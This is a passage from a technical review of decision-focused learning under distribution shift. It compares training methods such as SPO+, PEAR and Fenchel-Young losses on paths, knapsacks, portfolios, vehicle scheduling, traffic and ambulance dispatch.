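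PEAR comes closest to two-stage training. At degree 6 the difference between them is within the variation between seeds, and at degree 8 PEAR's regret varies by 9 points across seeds, more than the gap between the two methods. Lee and colleagues also write that PEAR degrades least of the solver-based methods, which isn't quite right, because at degree 8 its regret rises by 17.2 points and that of blackbox differentiation by 16.2. PEAR has the lowest regret of the solver-based methods after the change, mostly because it started much lower.

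For a firm whose trips run in both directions, the better method depends on the share of trips in the new direction. If the cheapest routes cost about the same in both directions, two-stage training at degree 8 overtakes SPO+ once about 27% of trips run in the new direction, and overtakes PEAR at about 60%. At degree 2, where SPO+ had almost no advantage in the original direction, two-stage training overtakes it at well under 1%.

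### Memorised paths or uncorrected errors

Lee and colleagues suggest that the other solver-based methods memorise optimal paths instead of learning costs that transfer. These methods can't have memorised individual answers, because they had low regret on unseen examples in the old direction. But a predictor could still have learned little more than which routes between two particular corners tend to be good.

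A more specific reason, from the theory of errors that cancel, is that solver-based losses leave some errors in the road costs uncorrected, and most of those errors matter on the other diagonal.

Shorter trips, from the top left corner to the centre of the grid along roads that lead right or down, would help to separate the two explanations. Any two such routes become complete training routes when extended along the same roads to the bottom right corner, so the training loss already compares them. If uncorrected errors are the problem, the predictors should do fairly well on these trips and badly on trips of the same length that lead right and up. If the predictors have memorised routes between two corners, they should do badly on both. Either way, some regret would remain on the short trips, because training only requires the best complete route to rank ahead of the others. The test could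 use the models that Lee and colleagues already trained.

The accuracy of the predicted road costs fits the second explanation. At degree 8, the methods with larger squared errors also have higher regret in the new direction, apart from a near tie between blackbox differentiation and the Fenchel-Young loss. At lower degrees, the Fenchel-Young loss has larger errors than we would expect from its regret, probably because its training doesn't fix the units of the costs. The theory doesn't explain all the differences between the solver-based methods. The size of the uncorrected errors depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, and Lee and colleagues used Adam, which can change these errors without pushing them towards zero.

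PEAR's better transfer may come from normal injection, the step that adds back a little of the error the projection removed. Without that step, PEAR would ignore the same errors as SPO+. The published comparison of PEAR with and without it covers only the old direction, where removing injection makes almost no difference at degree 8 (4.22% regret against 4.25%). Repeating the comparison in the new direction would be a small, useful experiment.

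### Smaller and larger knapsacks

The models were trained on knapsack instances with a capacity of half the total weight of the items. The table shows regret at degree 8, in per cent, when the capacity changes.

| Training method | 0.3 | 0.5 (training) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (MSE) | 4.25 | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 1.98 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 3.07 |
| Fenchel-Young with noise | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 3.31 |
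| Blackbox differentiation | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.85 | 4.26 |
| LAVA | 7.20 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 5.40 |
| PEAR | 1.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Solver-based training mostly keeps its advantage after a cut to 0.3. At that setting, SPO+ has less than half the regret of two-stage training, though LAVA does worse than both. At 0.9, two-stage training beats every solver-based method except PEAR, which matches two-stage training at degree 2 and has less than half its regret at degrees 4 to 8.

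This is roughly what the theory of the cut-off suggests, because with room for 90% of the weight the choice is mostly between items that were far below the cut-off during training. Negative forecasts could add to the problem, because the solver leaves out items with negative forecasts even when there is room. At a capacity of 0.5, that error does no harm if the item would have stayed out anyway.

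PEAR has the lowest average regret in 14 of the 16 combinations of degree and capacity, though Lee and colleagues write that it is consistently the best across all of them. SPO+ beats it by small margins at a capacity of 0.3 with degrees 2 and 4. At degree 2 and a capacity of 0.9, PEAR leads two-stage training by only 0.001 points.

They argue that two-stage training does poorly at a capacity of 0.3 because knapsack decisions depend on how the items rank, which solver-based methods learn and training on mean squared error does not. But two-stage training was already far behind at the training capacity. When the capacity fell to 0.3, its regret rose 1.9-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for SPO+ and 3.7-fold for PEAR. Most of its disadvantage at 0.3 therefore comes from fitting a straight line to strongly curved values, and little from the change in capacity.

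Unlike on the grid, forecast accuracy is a poor predictor of which method transfers. PEAR does better than two-stage training at every capacity, even though its squared error on the item values is about a third higher at degree 8 and almost five times as high at degree 4. Squared error also counts mistakes that don't change which items are chosen, such as doubling every value.

### Portfolios with short selling

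The portfolio models were trained under a long-only rule, which lets investors buy shares but not bet against them. The test allows short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares and gains if their price falls. The limit is the largest short position allowed in any one share, as a percentage of the portfolio's value. QPTH and CvxpyLayers are software packages for differentiating through a solver. The table gives normalised regret in per cent.

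| Training method | Limit 10% | Limit 30% | Limit 50% | Limit 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage (MSE) | 119.9 | 126.4 | 130.6 | 138.3 |
| PEAR | 124.1 | 136.5 | 142.6 | 153.4 |
| QPTH | 129.3 | 145.5 | 152.4 | 162.4 |
| CvxpyLayers | 129.8 | 149.0 | 156.9 | 167.6 |

A regret above 100% means the portfolios' total score, return minus a risk penalty, was below zero. No method handled short selling well, but two-stage training did best at every limit, and its lead over PEAR grew from 4 points to 15. Under the long-only rule, PEAR was 5 points ahead.

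A long-only portfolio leaves out a share whether its forecast return is −1% or −10%, so training through the solver does not correct errors in the size of such negative forecasts. Once short selling is allowed, the shares with the worst forecasts become the most attractive to short, and a forecast of −10% leads to a much larger position than −1%. As in the long-only test, some of the regret may also reflect changes in the market.

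PEAR had the lowest regret of the solver-based methods under all three changes, but two-stage training did better in the path and portfolio tests. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that PEAR consistently maintains the lowest regret therefore holds only among the solver-based methods.

### Reusing a predictor with another solver or task

Automated planning software finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions, such as loading a truck and driving it to a customer, that reaches a goal. *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning* (Mandi, Höller and colleagues, 2024) trains cost predictors for such software. Its experiments accidentally test reuse, because the software does not accept negative costs and a predictor may output them.

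In one experiment, linear predictors for grid paths were trained through a solver that accepts negative costs. Their forecasts were then passed to the planning software, with any negative values replaced by zero. This more than doubled the regret of SPO+, raising it by 10.6 points on 5-by-5 grids and 14.7 points on 10-by-10 grids, while the regret of two-stage training changed by less than a point. SPO+ had lower regret than two-stage training on both grids with the original solver, but much higher regret after the switch.

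Adding the same constant to all forecasts, just large enough to remove the negative ones, almost exactly restored the original regret. This works because every route on their grid has the same number of roads, so the constant raises every route's total by the same amount. It would not work on an ordinary street map, where routes can have different numbers of roads. If a three-road route has a forecast total of 2 and a two-road route has a total of 3, adding 5 to every road changes the totals to 17 and 13 and reverses the choice.

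The same paper also covers truck deliveries and the movements of Mars rovers. Each predictor was trained and tested on a single planning problem, so the experiments don't show how well the predictors would work with new goals, which planning software gets for nearly every job in practice.

Changing the objective can also change how much a shift matters. In *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Warcraft maps with one set of terrain costs, then fine-tuned them on a few maps with another. In one version the objective was to minimise path cost, and in the other to minimise both cost and length. The same changes in terrain costs did less harm in the second version, as expected, since path length doesn't depend on any forecast. But each network kept the same objective throughout, so the experiment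 doesn't test a predictor trained for one objective and used for the other.

Sometimes the constraints contain unknown quantities, such as the weights of the items in a knapsack. If the forecast weights are too low, the knapsack may end up overloaded, and if they are too high, the solver may rule out the best selection. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, use one loss for each kind of mistake and let the user set the balance between them. With a single setting of that balance, their method matched or beat earlier ones on both kinds of mistake. The experiments do not change the number or form of the constraints.

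Predicted constraints can be even less accurate than predicted costs. *Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (2022) describes a method for knapsack problems with unknown prices and weights. When there was no penalty for overloading the knapsack, the method had low regret, but its predictions were wrong by several orders of magnitude. The experiment scales down any selection that is too heavy, so badly wrong weights can add little regret. Those weights would be useless for deciding whether a van can safely carry a load.

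### Mixing in a prediction loss

An engineer can discourage such drift by adding mean squared error to the solver-based loss. For a linear predictor with separate coefficients for each road, even a small weight on the added term should help. Squared error splits into a part for the 16 combinations of road costs that affect the training routes and a part for the other 24. The solver-based loss depends only on the 16, so the mixed loss fits the other 24 by least squares, as two-stage training would. A 1% weight on squared error would lead to the same forecasts of those 24 combinations as a 100% weight, although training would take longer to reach them.

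The weight still matters for the 16 combinations, because a route in a new direction depends on both groups. If the solver-based loss has increased the gaps between the training routes to several times their true size, those gaps can outweigh the correct forecasts of the rest. In a neural network with shared layers, the two groups also interfere with each other, so the split is no longer exact.

When the constraints stay the same, mixing the prediction and decision losses helps on some problems but not others. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, tried fixed weights and several ways of combining the two gradients. They divide regret by that of a very bad decision, so 1 is the worst score. On a knapsack with equal weights, two-stage training scored 0.26 and the decision loss alone 0.19, while mixtures with 1% to 90% of the weight on the decision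 loss all scored about 0.06. On an advertising budget problem, the decision loss alone scored 0.16, and every fixed-weight mixture scored worse.

One cause is that the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as that of the decision loss, so it dominated when the two were simply added. In the advertising problem, the two gradients also often pointed in conflicting directions. Jeon and colleagues scale both gradients to the same length and move in the direction halfway between them. In another version, the prediction part fades out after about 50 passes through the data. Both versions scored about 0.10 on the advertising problem. The results varied a lot between runs, especially when training used only one of the losses.

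None of these tests changed the constraints after training. The closest evidence comes from PEAR, whose normal injection works much like a small prediction loss. At degree 8, PEAR had half the regret of SPO+ in the new direction, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Training on several problems at once

Another remedy is to train one predictor on many versions of the problem. *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize* (Tang and Khalil, 2022) did this on a network of 30 places. Some tasks were to find the shortest tour of 15 to 22 stops, and others were to find the shortest path between two places. All the tasks used the same forecast of travel costs, and the training loss was the sum of their SPO+ or Fenchel-Young losses. Sharing the forecast avoids the inconsistency of separate predictors, which would produce different forecasts for the same road.

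With 100 training examples, the best results came from a shared predictor that combined the task losses with mean squared error and adjusted the loss weights during training to keep the gradients similar in size. Adding mean squared error consistently improved the SPO+ versions. More tasks also helped, especially with the tours. With 1,000 examples, training on several tasks no longer beat training on each one separately. Two-stage training had the lowest squared error but much higher regret.

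These results are for new inputs to the tasks used in training. To find out whether variety helps with unfamiliar constraints, Tang and Khalil would have had to hold some trips out of training and test on them. The theory suggests that the choice of trips matters more than their number. On the 5-by-5 grid, training on both diagonals would cover 32 of the 40 combinations of road costs. The remaining eight include the overall level of the costs, which matters when routes differ in their number of roads. For a knapsack, training at capacities between 0.3 and 0.9 would move the cut-off through most of the items.

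Each extra training task adds at least one solver call per example, and a misspecified model has to spread its limited accuracy over more decisions. At degree 8, a linear predictor trained on every possible trip might lose much of the advantage that SPO+ has on a single trip.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the problem changes. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) recommends tailoring a model to its objective when the task is stable and specialised. When tasks change but share the same unknowns, it suggests that a generative model may be worth the extra data and computing power it needs. One team would maintain the model and supply possible outcomes, such as scenarios for tomorrow's demand, for other teams to use in their own optimisation problems. The paper notes that single-task regret bounds do not measure the value of this reuse. A shared model can become invalid when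 a new task changes the unknowns, for example when a shop starts setting prices that affect demand.

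## Structured-learning studies on unseen and larger instances

Structured learning can handle problems larger than those in training because it applies the same scoring rule to every road, job or connection, however many there are. As in the airline example, the scores are usually inputs to a solver for an easier problem than the real one. Researchers have trained such systems on small scheduling problems and tested them on problems up to 100 times as large.

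### Vehicle schedules with random delays

Suppose a firm has a day's list of tasks in different places, each with a planned start and end time, and has to assign them to vehicles. Every vehicle costs money, so the firm wants to use few of them. But if the schedule is tight, a delay on one task makes the vehicle late for the next. Dalle and colleagues calculate the total delay of a task as

its own delay + max(total delay of the vehicle's previous task − slack, 0),

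where the slack is the spare time between the two tasks. Say the first task runs 12 minutes late and the slack before the second is 5 minutes. The second task also has a delay of 4 minutes of its own, so its total delay is 4 + 7 = 11 minutes. If the slack before the third task is 10 minutes, the vehicle reaches it 1 minute late. Had the vehicle started its day with the second task, it would have reached the third on time. The cost of the connection between the second and third tasks therefore depends on what the vehicle did earlier, and no fixed cost per connection can be right.

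The best schedule minimises vehicle costs plus the average delay cost over a set of delay scenarios. A commercial solver can easily find it for up to 25 tasks, but not for hundreds. The learned system therefore gives each connection an artificial cost, and a standard algorithm can solve the resulting network flow problem for thousands of tasks in seconds.

The artificial cost is a weighted sum of features of the connection. For example, the two features might be length in kilometres, with a weight of 1, and the fraction of scenarios in which delays exceed the slack, with a weight of 50. A 12-kilometre connection whose slack is exceeded in 30% of scenarios would then cost 12 + 15 = 27. Dalle and colleagues use 20 features and Parmentier uses 23. Both sets include quantiles of the slack, which summarise any number of scenarios in a fixed number of values. An instance with 50 tasks has at most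 1,225 possible connections and one with 5,000 tasks has at most about 12.5 million, but the same 20 or so weights apply to both.

To learn the weights by imitation, an engineer first computes good schedules for small instances with a slow method, then trains on them, usually with a Fenchel-Young loss. Learning by experience needs no example schedules, because it trains on the real cost of the flow algorithm's schedules under the delay scenarios.

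### From 50 tasks to 5,000

Parmentier trained the same scoring rule in several ways and tested it on new instances with 50 to 5,000 tasks. The imitation models learned from 50 instances with 50 tasks each, because exact solvers could not provide example schedules for larger ones. Learning by experience doesn't need example schedules, so Parmentier also trained with it on two other sets, one of 100 instances with 50 to 200 tasks and one of 35 instances with 50 to 1,000 tasks. The table shows the average gap to the best known schedule, in per cent.

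| Training loss | Tasks in training | Test: 50–100 tasks | Test: 200–750 tasks | Test: 1,000–5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, maximum likelihood | 50 | 9.47 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, Fenchel-Young | 50 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Experience | 50 | 4.37 | 3.65 | 3.29 |
| Experience | 50–200 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 2.85 |
| Experience | 50–1,000 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The maximum-likelihood loss is an older method that treats each example schedule as a random draw from a probability distribution over schedules.

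The Fenchel-Young model did well on instances up to 100 times as large as those it was trained on, and took about 19 seconds on average for the largest group. The gaps are measured against the best known schedule, which is the best that any tested method found, since no exact algorithm can solve instances of this size. A gap of 0.07% therefore means that the last model nearly always beat or matched the others, but its schedules may still be some way from the optimum. The falling gaps in the first two rows don't show that larger instances are easier, since the comparison schedules may be worse there.

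The best model overall was trained on the fewest instances but the widest range of sizes. Training on instances of 50 to 200 tasks gave the best schedules on small instances but much worse ones beyond 1,000 tasks, so using the true cost in training does not by itself ensure good results on larger instances. When Parmentier smoothed the training objective with random noise, a wider range of sizes no longer helped, and the average gap over the whole test set was 1.1% with either of the two larger training sets. Parmentier concludes that smoothing tends to worsen performance, but it reduced the gap from 3.9% to 2.6% when all the training instances had 50 tasks.

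Parmentier's convergence theorem may seem to promise that size doesn't matter. With high probability, the average cost of the learned system exceeds that of the best weights by at most

24√π·M·d/(σ√n) + √(2·log(2/δ)/n),

where d is the number of weights, M limits their size, σ is the strength of the smoothing, n is the number of training instances and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of tasks does not appear, because the number of weights is the same at any size. However, like other generalisation bounds, the theorem covers new instances from the same mix of sizes, but not a jump from 50 tasks to 5,000. It is also numerically very loose. With 23 weights between −10 and 10, σ = 1 and 100 instances, the bound is about 980 on a scale where costs lie between 0 and 1.

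### Small flaws in the examples

Dalle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a clearer failure. They trained on 50 instances with 25, 50 or 100 tasks and tested on up to 1,000 tasks. All the instances cover an area of the same size, so trips between tasks get shorter as the number of tasks grows, and the average cost per task should fall.

| Training | Tasks in training | Cost per task, 100 tasks | 300 tasks | 500 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
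|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 25 | 207.1 | 186.7 | 182.6 | 177.3 |
| Imitation | 50 | 206.0 | 193.1 | 194.5 | 199.4 |
| Imitation | 100 | 206.8 | 195.5 | 207.0 | 227.1 |
| Experience | 25 | 204.9 | 184.7 | 181.3 | 177.0 |
| Experience | 50 | 205.0 | 184.3 | 180.5 | 176.0 |
| Experience | 100 | 205.0 | 184.6 | 181.1 | 176.7 |

The three models trained by experience kept improving up to 1,000 tasks, even the one trained only on 25-task instances. The imitation model trained on 25-task instances did nearly as well. But the other two imitation models got worse beyond 300 tasks, and the one trained on the largest instances did worst. At 1,000 tasks, its schedules cost 28% more than those of the imitation model trained on 25-task instances.

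Dalle and colleagues suggest that the training examples caused the problem. They had optimal schedules for 25 tasks, but for 50 and 100 tasks they used a local search, which finds good schedules but not always the best. This explanation fits Parmentier's results, where an imitation model trained on 50-task schedules from an exact solver did not break down.

The flaws in the examples were small, though. On instances with 100 tasks, the models trained by experience produced schedules that cost only about 2% less than the examples, so the examples were perhaps a few per cent from optimal. Such flaws may matter more in larger instances because each task has many more possible successors. The flow algorithm picks the connections with the lowest artificial cost, so if the scoring rule sets that cost too low for some type of bad connection, a larger instance contains more of them to pick. The features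 also change with size. Sparse training instances contain few very short connections, for example, so a change of size is partly a covariate shift.

An engineer would not have noticed the problem on instances of the training size (100 tasks), where all six models were within about 1% of each other. Testing on a few larger instances would have exposed it. Such a test doesn't require optimal schedules, because the cost of a schedule is easy to calculate.

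The two studies differ on which training method is better. On the same 50 instances, Parmentier's Fenchel-Young model had an average gap of 1.0%, against 3.9% for learning by experience, while Dalle and colleagues found learning by experience at least slightly better at almost every size. To learn by experience, Parmentier tried 1,000 settings of the weights with a global search called DIRECT, whereas Dalle and colleagues used gradient descent on a smoothed cost. On the 50-task training set, a second search method found weights with a training cost 1% lower than DIRECT's, so part of the disadvantage of learning by experience in Parmentier's study may come from the search. Dalle and colleagues had to tune the noise level of their gradient method carefully, and training took 200 passes through the data, compared with 50 for imitation.

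### Sorting thousands of jobs

Parmentier ran a similar test on the single-machine scheduling problem, in which the solver sorts jobs by an artificial processing time. The scoring rule uses 66 features for each job, several of which stay on the same scale whatever the size of the instance. For example, one feature is the job's position in a simple ordering divided by the number of jobs, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

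Parmentier's generator also keeps larger instances similar to small ones, so the test changes little besides the number of jobs. Processing times are random numbers between 1 and 100, and the period over which jobs arrive grows in proportion to the number of jobs. A factor between 0.2 and 3 sets how crowded the machine is, and the training and test sets cover the same ten values of this factor. The table shows the average percentage gap to the best known schedule when the system returns the sorted order without further improvement.

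| Training | 50–150 jobs | 200–750 jobs | 1,000–3,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on 50–110 jobs | 1.13 | 1.80 | 2.50 |
| Experience on 50–3,000 jobs | 1.38 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Experience on 50–3,000 jobs, with local search | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.7 |

The imitation model gets slightly worse as instances get larger, while the model trained by experience gets better. The models differ in both their loss and the size of their training instances, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. On small instances, the largest gap was 24.5% for the model trained by experience and 8.6% for the imitation model.

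The last row shows how specialised learned settings can become. In this version, training ran a local search after the sorting step and measured the cost of the improved schedule. The model has an average gap of 0.02% when the same local search follows it at test time. Without the search, the gap is over 10%, because training never penalised an order that the local search could repair. The predictors in the planning experiments of Mandi, Höller and colleagues had a similar weakness when the solver changed.

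Parmentier's most thorough procedure tries 150 slightly different sets of weights, improves each resulting schedule and keeps the best. All three models then have average gaps of 0.05% or less at every size, but their running times differ because a better starting order needs less repair. On instances with at least 1,000 jobs, the procedure took 209 seconds on average with the imitation model, 51 seconds with the model trained by experience and 14 seconds with the one trained with local search.

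### A shortest-path solver that plays games

New instances can also differ in content rather than size. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) tested this with simple video games in which a character crosses a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. An image network looks at two successive frames and predicts a cost for each cell at each of the next few time steps. A second network predicts where the character is and where it should go. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the lowest-cost path through cells and time steps, the character makes the first move, and the system plans again from the next frame.

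Adding time to the costs lets the path pass through a cell just before a box arrives there, and it keeps the planning problem small. On a 5-by-5 grid with three boxes that can each be in five positions, a plan over ten time steps needs only 25 × 10 = 250 combinations of cell and time, while the full game has 25 × 5³ = 3,125 states. This works because the character's moves do not affect the boxes.

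The researchers used blackbox differentiation to train the networks to reproduce expert players' paths, then tested them on new levels. In a maze game, the system solved nearly 80% of new levels after training on 100. Two reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by trial and error, did not reach that rate with 1,000 training levels, and one of them needed 200,000 levels to match the solver-based system's result with 1,000. In a game where a fox has to reach a jewel without being hit by falling boxes, the system solved a third of 1,000 new levels after training on 30 expert paths. A network that copied the expert's moves without a solver solved fewer than 50.

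In a game about crossing lanes of traffic, the better reinforcement-learning method had a higher success rate than the solver-based system, although its paths were longer. The reinforcement-learning methods had no expert paths to learn from, so the fairest comparison is between the solver-based system and the copying network, which used the same expert data and the same type of image network. Those two systems solved practically all their training levels, so the difference between them on new levels reflects how well they generalise.

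That comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of training through it, because the copying network has neither. An engineer could keep the solver without training through it by teaching the image network to predict which cells the boxes will occupy, turning those forecasts into costs and running the same path algorithm. The method also assumes that the grid and the five possible moves are known and fixed, so the results apply to new levels of a familiar game and give little evidence about larger maps or different rules.

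### Traffic on unseen road networks

*WardropNet* (Jungel, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to predict traffic. Transport planners often describe traffic by its equilibrium, the state in which no driver can shorten their trip by changing route. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads that take 10 and 12 minutes when empty, and each driver adds a minute to the travel time on their road. In equilibrium, six take the first road, four take the second, and every trip takes 16 minutes. A detailed traffic simulation can take hours or days to find the equilibrium of a real network.

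In WardropNet, a neural network uses each road's features, such as its length, capacity and the number of homes and workplaces nearby, to predict how its travel time rises with traffic. A solver then computes the flows. The training data contain observed flows but no travel-time functions, so Jungel and colleagues trained the network with a Fenchel-Young loss on the flows.

The solver-based versions were compared with the same neural network predicting the flow on each road directly, and with a graph neural network, which also passes information between neighbouring roads. Each of the six scenarios had nine training, five validation and six test instances. The table shows how much the best solver-based version reduced the average error compared with the best network without a solver.

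| Scenario | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Artificial network, homes and workplaces spread evenly | 60% |
| Artificial network, homes in one corner and workplaces in the opposite one | 75% |
| Artificial network, simulated rush hours | 7% |
| The same, with flows predicted over time | 23% |
| Districts of Berlin, real travel patterns | 72% |
| Districts of Berlin, artificial trips within the district | 71% |

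The direct network's error was more than twice as large in the second scenario as in the first, because a road's surroundings are less predictive of its traffic when everyone drives from one corner to the other. In Berlin, the network predicted the average flow well but missed the concentration of traffic on main roads.

These tests use new road networks, but Jungel and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the six scenarios and tested it on instances of the same kind. Although the second scenario is harder than the first, its results don't show how a model trained on evenly spread trips would perform in a city where everyone commutes the same way. Running the models from one scenario on the test instances of another would show that.

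The solver also uses the origin and destination of every trip to compute an equilibrium, whereas the direct network's features only include counts of homes and workplaces around each road. Some of the reduction in error therefore comes from extra data. Jungel and colleagues also say that their networks without a solver are not the best available for traffic prediction. They chose these networks to isolate the effect of the solver.

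Training through a solver is not enough if the simplified problem it solves is a poor fit. In one version, the network predicted only each road's travel time when empty, and travel times rose with traffic in the same way on every road. Although this version used the same type of network and was also trained through the solver, it did worse than both networks without a solver in the first simulated rush-hour scenario. The most accurate version let each road's travel time rise in steps. Jungel and colleagues point out that the simulator that produced the data also models queues, in which delays appear only after a road fills up.

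### Feasibility, shared scoring and the training loss

In these systems, the solver guarantees a feasible answer, the same rule scores every element, and training uses the quality of the decision or its similarity to a good one. Any of these could explain the systems' success, but only the last is specific to decision-focused learning.

The strongest evidence is for including a solver. The games, the traffic tests and the original Warcraft experiment all compare a network with a solver to one without, and the network with a solver often does far better on new inputs. A solver can ensure that a vehicle schedule of any size covers every task exactly once, while a network without one would have to learn this from examples. But feasible schedules can still be poor. In Dalle and colleagues' experiment, the schedules with 28% extra cost were all feasible.

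A system can't run on a larger instance without sharing its scoring rule across elements, so researchers can't remove the sharing and repeat the test. The traffic experiments show that sharing is not enough. The direct network also applies one rule to every road and runs on any road network, but its errors are much larger. A rule that scores each element separately ignores the rest of the instance unless the features describe it. Graph neural networks can take neighbours into account, and Dalle and colleagues got better results with one than with a linear rule on a network design problem. It is less clear whether this makes a system more or less reliable at new sizes, since a connection in a larger instance has different neighbours.

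To isolate the effect of the training loss, a study has to keep the solver, scoring rule and training instances the same. Two of Parmentier's comparisons do this, as does Dalle and colleagues' comparison of imitation with experience. With the same 50 vehicle-scheduling instances for training, Parmentier's average gap over the whole test set was 5.1% with the maximum-likelihood loss, 1.0% with the Fenchel-Young loss and 3.9% with learning by experience. The choice of loss therefore matters a great deal, even with a good solver and a shared scoring rule. On 80 Warcraft maps, Dalle and colleagues found almost no gap to the lowest-cost paths with SPO+, which had the true cell costs, compared with gaps below 5% for Fenchel-Young training on paths and 7% for learning by experience.

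All these losses train on decisions. None of the studies includes a two-stage predictor with the same scoring rule and solver, so they can't show whether training on decisions is better than training on a prediction loss when instances grow. Mandi and colleagues compared the two on the Warcraft maps, but only at the training size.

In vehicle scheduling, a two-stage version would need a target for each connection, and an obvious target is the average delay that the first task passes on to the second. A regression on the same 20 features could learn this from past schedules, and would be a baseline that takes little compute. It would miss some of the effect of earlier tasks on the delay passed on, and Parmentier notes that the artificial costs that work best are not the expected delays. In the earlier example, a regression that assumed no delay carried over from earlier tasks would predict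 no delay between the second and third tasks, although 1 minute passes on. But the regression's errors might grow less with instance size, because its targets don't depend on which schedules an imperfect search found.

### The 2026 survey's verdict on shift

Schiffer and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2026 and concluded that generalisation under distribution shift "remains poorly understood", because most methods assume that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. They list bounds that hold under such shifts as an open research problem, and add that the lack of standard benchmarks makes studies hard to compare.

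The studies in this section mostly support that judgement. The games and traffic tests use new instances from the same source. The scheduling studies change the instance size, but the generator still draws tasks, delays and processing times in the same way. None of these tests makes delays longer or more frequent, as a bad winter might.

Size is the best-studied change, and the conclusion about it is a little too pessimistic. Several models worked on instances 40 to 100 times larger than those in training. Models seem more reliable if they were trained on optimal examples or on several instance sizes, though some trained on the true cost of schedules did well without either. These patterns come from a few experiments, and nobody has directly tested the explanations for them. Repeating the 100-task experiment with better example schedules would show whether the examples caused the breakdown.

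The survey also says that the quality of an imitation model is limited by the quality of its examples, but Dalle and colleagues found that imitation models sometimes outperformed their examples. On new instances with 100 tasks, the model trained on 100-task schedules had average costs 1.2% lower than the local search that produced its examples, and the model trained on 50-task schedules had average costs 1.6% lower. A scoring rule with only 20 weights can't reproduce every mistake in the examples, so it averages some of them out. At 1,000 tasks, however, the same two models were the worst of the six.

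Evidence is also missing on how the trained models handle changes in prices. The training cost in vehicle scheduling combines a price per vehicle and a price per minute of delay, so the learned weights depend on both. If the price of delay doubles, the best schedule uses more vehicles and leaves more slack, but the artificial costs stay the same unless the prices are among the features. A regression that predicted delays in minutes would avoid this problem, because the firm could multiply its forecasts by the new price. Parmentier and Dalle et al. have both published their code, so other researchers could test this by changing one price in the cost function and rerunning the trained models.

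## Sequential dispatch problems and field use

Planners can work out the vehicle schedules in the previous section before the day begins, but an ambulance service has to decide call by call, and each decision affects where the ambulances will be when the next call comes in. A trained system's own decisions can therefore lead to situations unlike those in its training data, as with the van dispatching system in the first section.

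### Mistakes that change the next inputs

An engineer creates the training examples by computing the best decisions for past days with a planner that is given every call in advance. This planner always has an ambulance waiting at the right end of town. The trained system has to decide before the calls come in, so sooner or later it leaves all its ambulances at the wrong end. The training data contain no examples of recovering from that position, so its next decision may also be poor.

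The state x is everything the system knows when it decides, such as the positions of the ambulances and the open calls. If w̄(x) is the planner's decision in state x, training and use average the same loss over different states:

loss in training = average of L(f(x), w̄(x)) over the states that the planner visits,

loss in use = average of L(f(x), w̄(x)) over the states that f itself leads to.

The predictor f appears twice in the second line, because changing the predictor also changes the states it will meet.

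Small errors can add up quickly. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1% of familiar states, and after its first mistake it never returns to them and makes a poor decision every time. Over 100 decisions it will make about 37 poor ones on average, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later states. Better predictions help, but no system without the planner's foresight could stay for long in the states the planner visits.

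The usual remedy in imitation learning is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) credits it to Ross and colleagues (2011) and describes it as a loop.

1. Run through a recorded day. At each step, carry out either the planner's decision or the trained system's, chosen at random.
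2. For every state along the way, record what the planner would have done from there.
3. Retrain the predictor on all the examples collected so far.
4. Repeat, usually leaving more and more of the decisions to the trained system, and keep the version that does best on validation data.

The training data then include states that the system's own mistakes led to, each paired with the planner's solution from that point. But the planner has to solve the rest of the day again for each of these states, and this can't be done before training because the states depend on the current predictor.

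Rautenstrauß and Schiffer propose a method that needs less computation because it prepares all the extra examples in advance. The computer picks a random time in a recorded day and runs a deliberately poor policy up to that point. The planner then solves the rest of the day, and its first decision becomes a training example. These examples show how to recover from mistakes, though not necessarily the ones the trained system will make.

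### Ambulances in San Francisco

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer used records of emergency calls in San Francisco to test a system that decides which ambulance to send to each call and where an ambulance should wait after it finishes a job. A linear model or a neural network scores each possible assignment, using features such as the distance, the number of idle ambulances nearby and the number of recent calls in the area. A matching algorithm then picks the set of assignments with the highest total score. They trained the model with a Fenchel-Young loss to reproduce the decisions of a planner that knows all the calls in advance and minimises the average response time.

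The training examples were 250 decisions from one week in October 2023, and the test covered the last two weeks of that month. In the version with added states, 80 of the 250 examples came from poor policies. The tests simulated midnight to 6 a.m., which averaged 37 calls, and noon to 6 p.m., which averaged 72. The fleet had either 50 ambulances, as in the real service, or 25.

Two standard rules served as baselines for the system. Both send the nearest idle ambulance to each call. Afterwards, one returns the ambulance to a fixed home base, and the other sends it to the nearest station.

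With 25 ambulances, the neural network did better than the linear model, and the added states improved it further. At night, the network cut the average response time by 13.0% compared with the home-base rule and by 8.0% compared with the nearest-station rule. In the afternoon, when the ambulances were busy more than half the time, the reductions were 7.3% and 2.5%.

With 50 ambulances, most of the trained systems beat both rules, the home-base rule by up to 19% and the nearest-station rule by up to 28%. Training on the planner's states alone was generally better in this case, though, than adding examples of recovery. With so many spare ambulances, one poor decision rarely leaves a district uncovered, so the system has less need for those examples, and each one added replaced one of the planner's.

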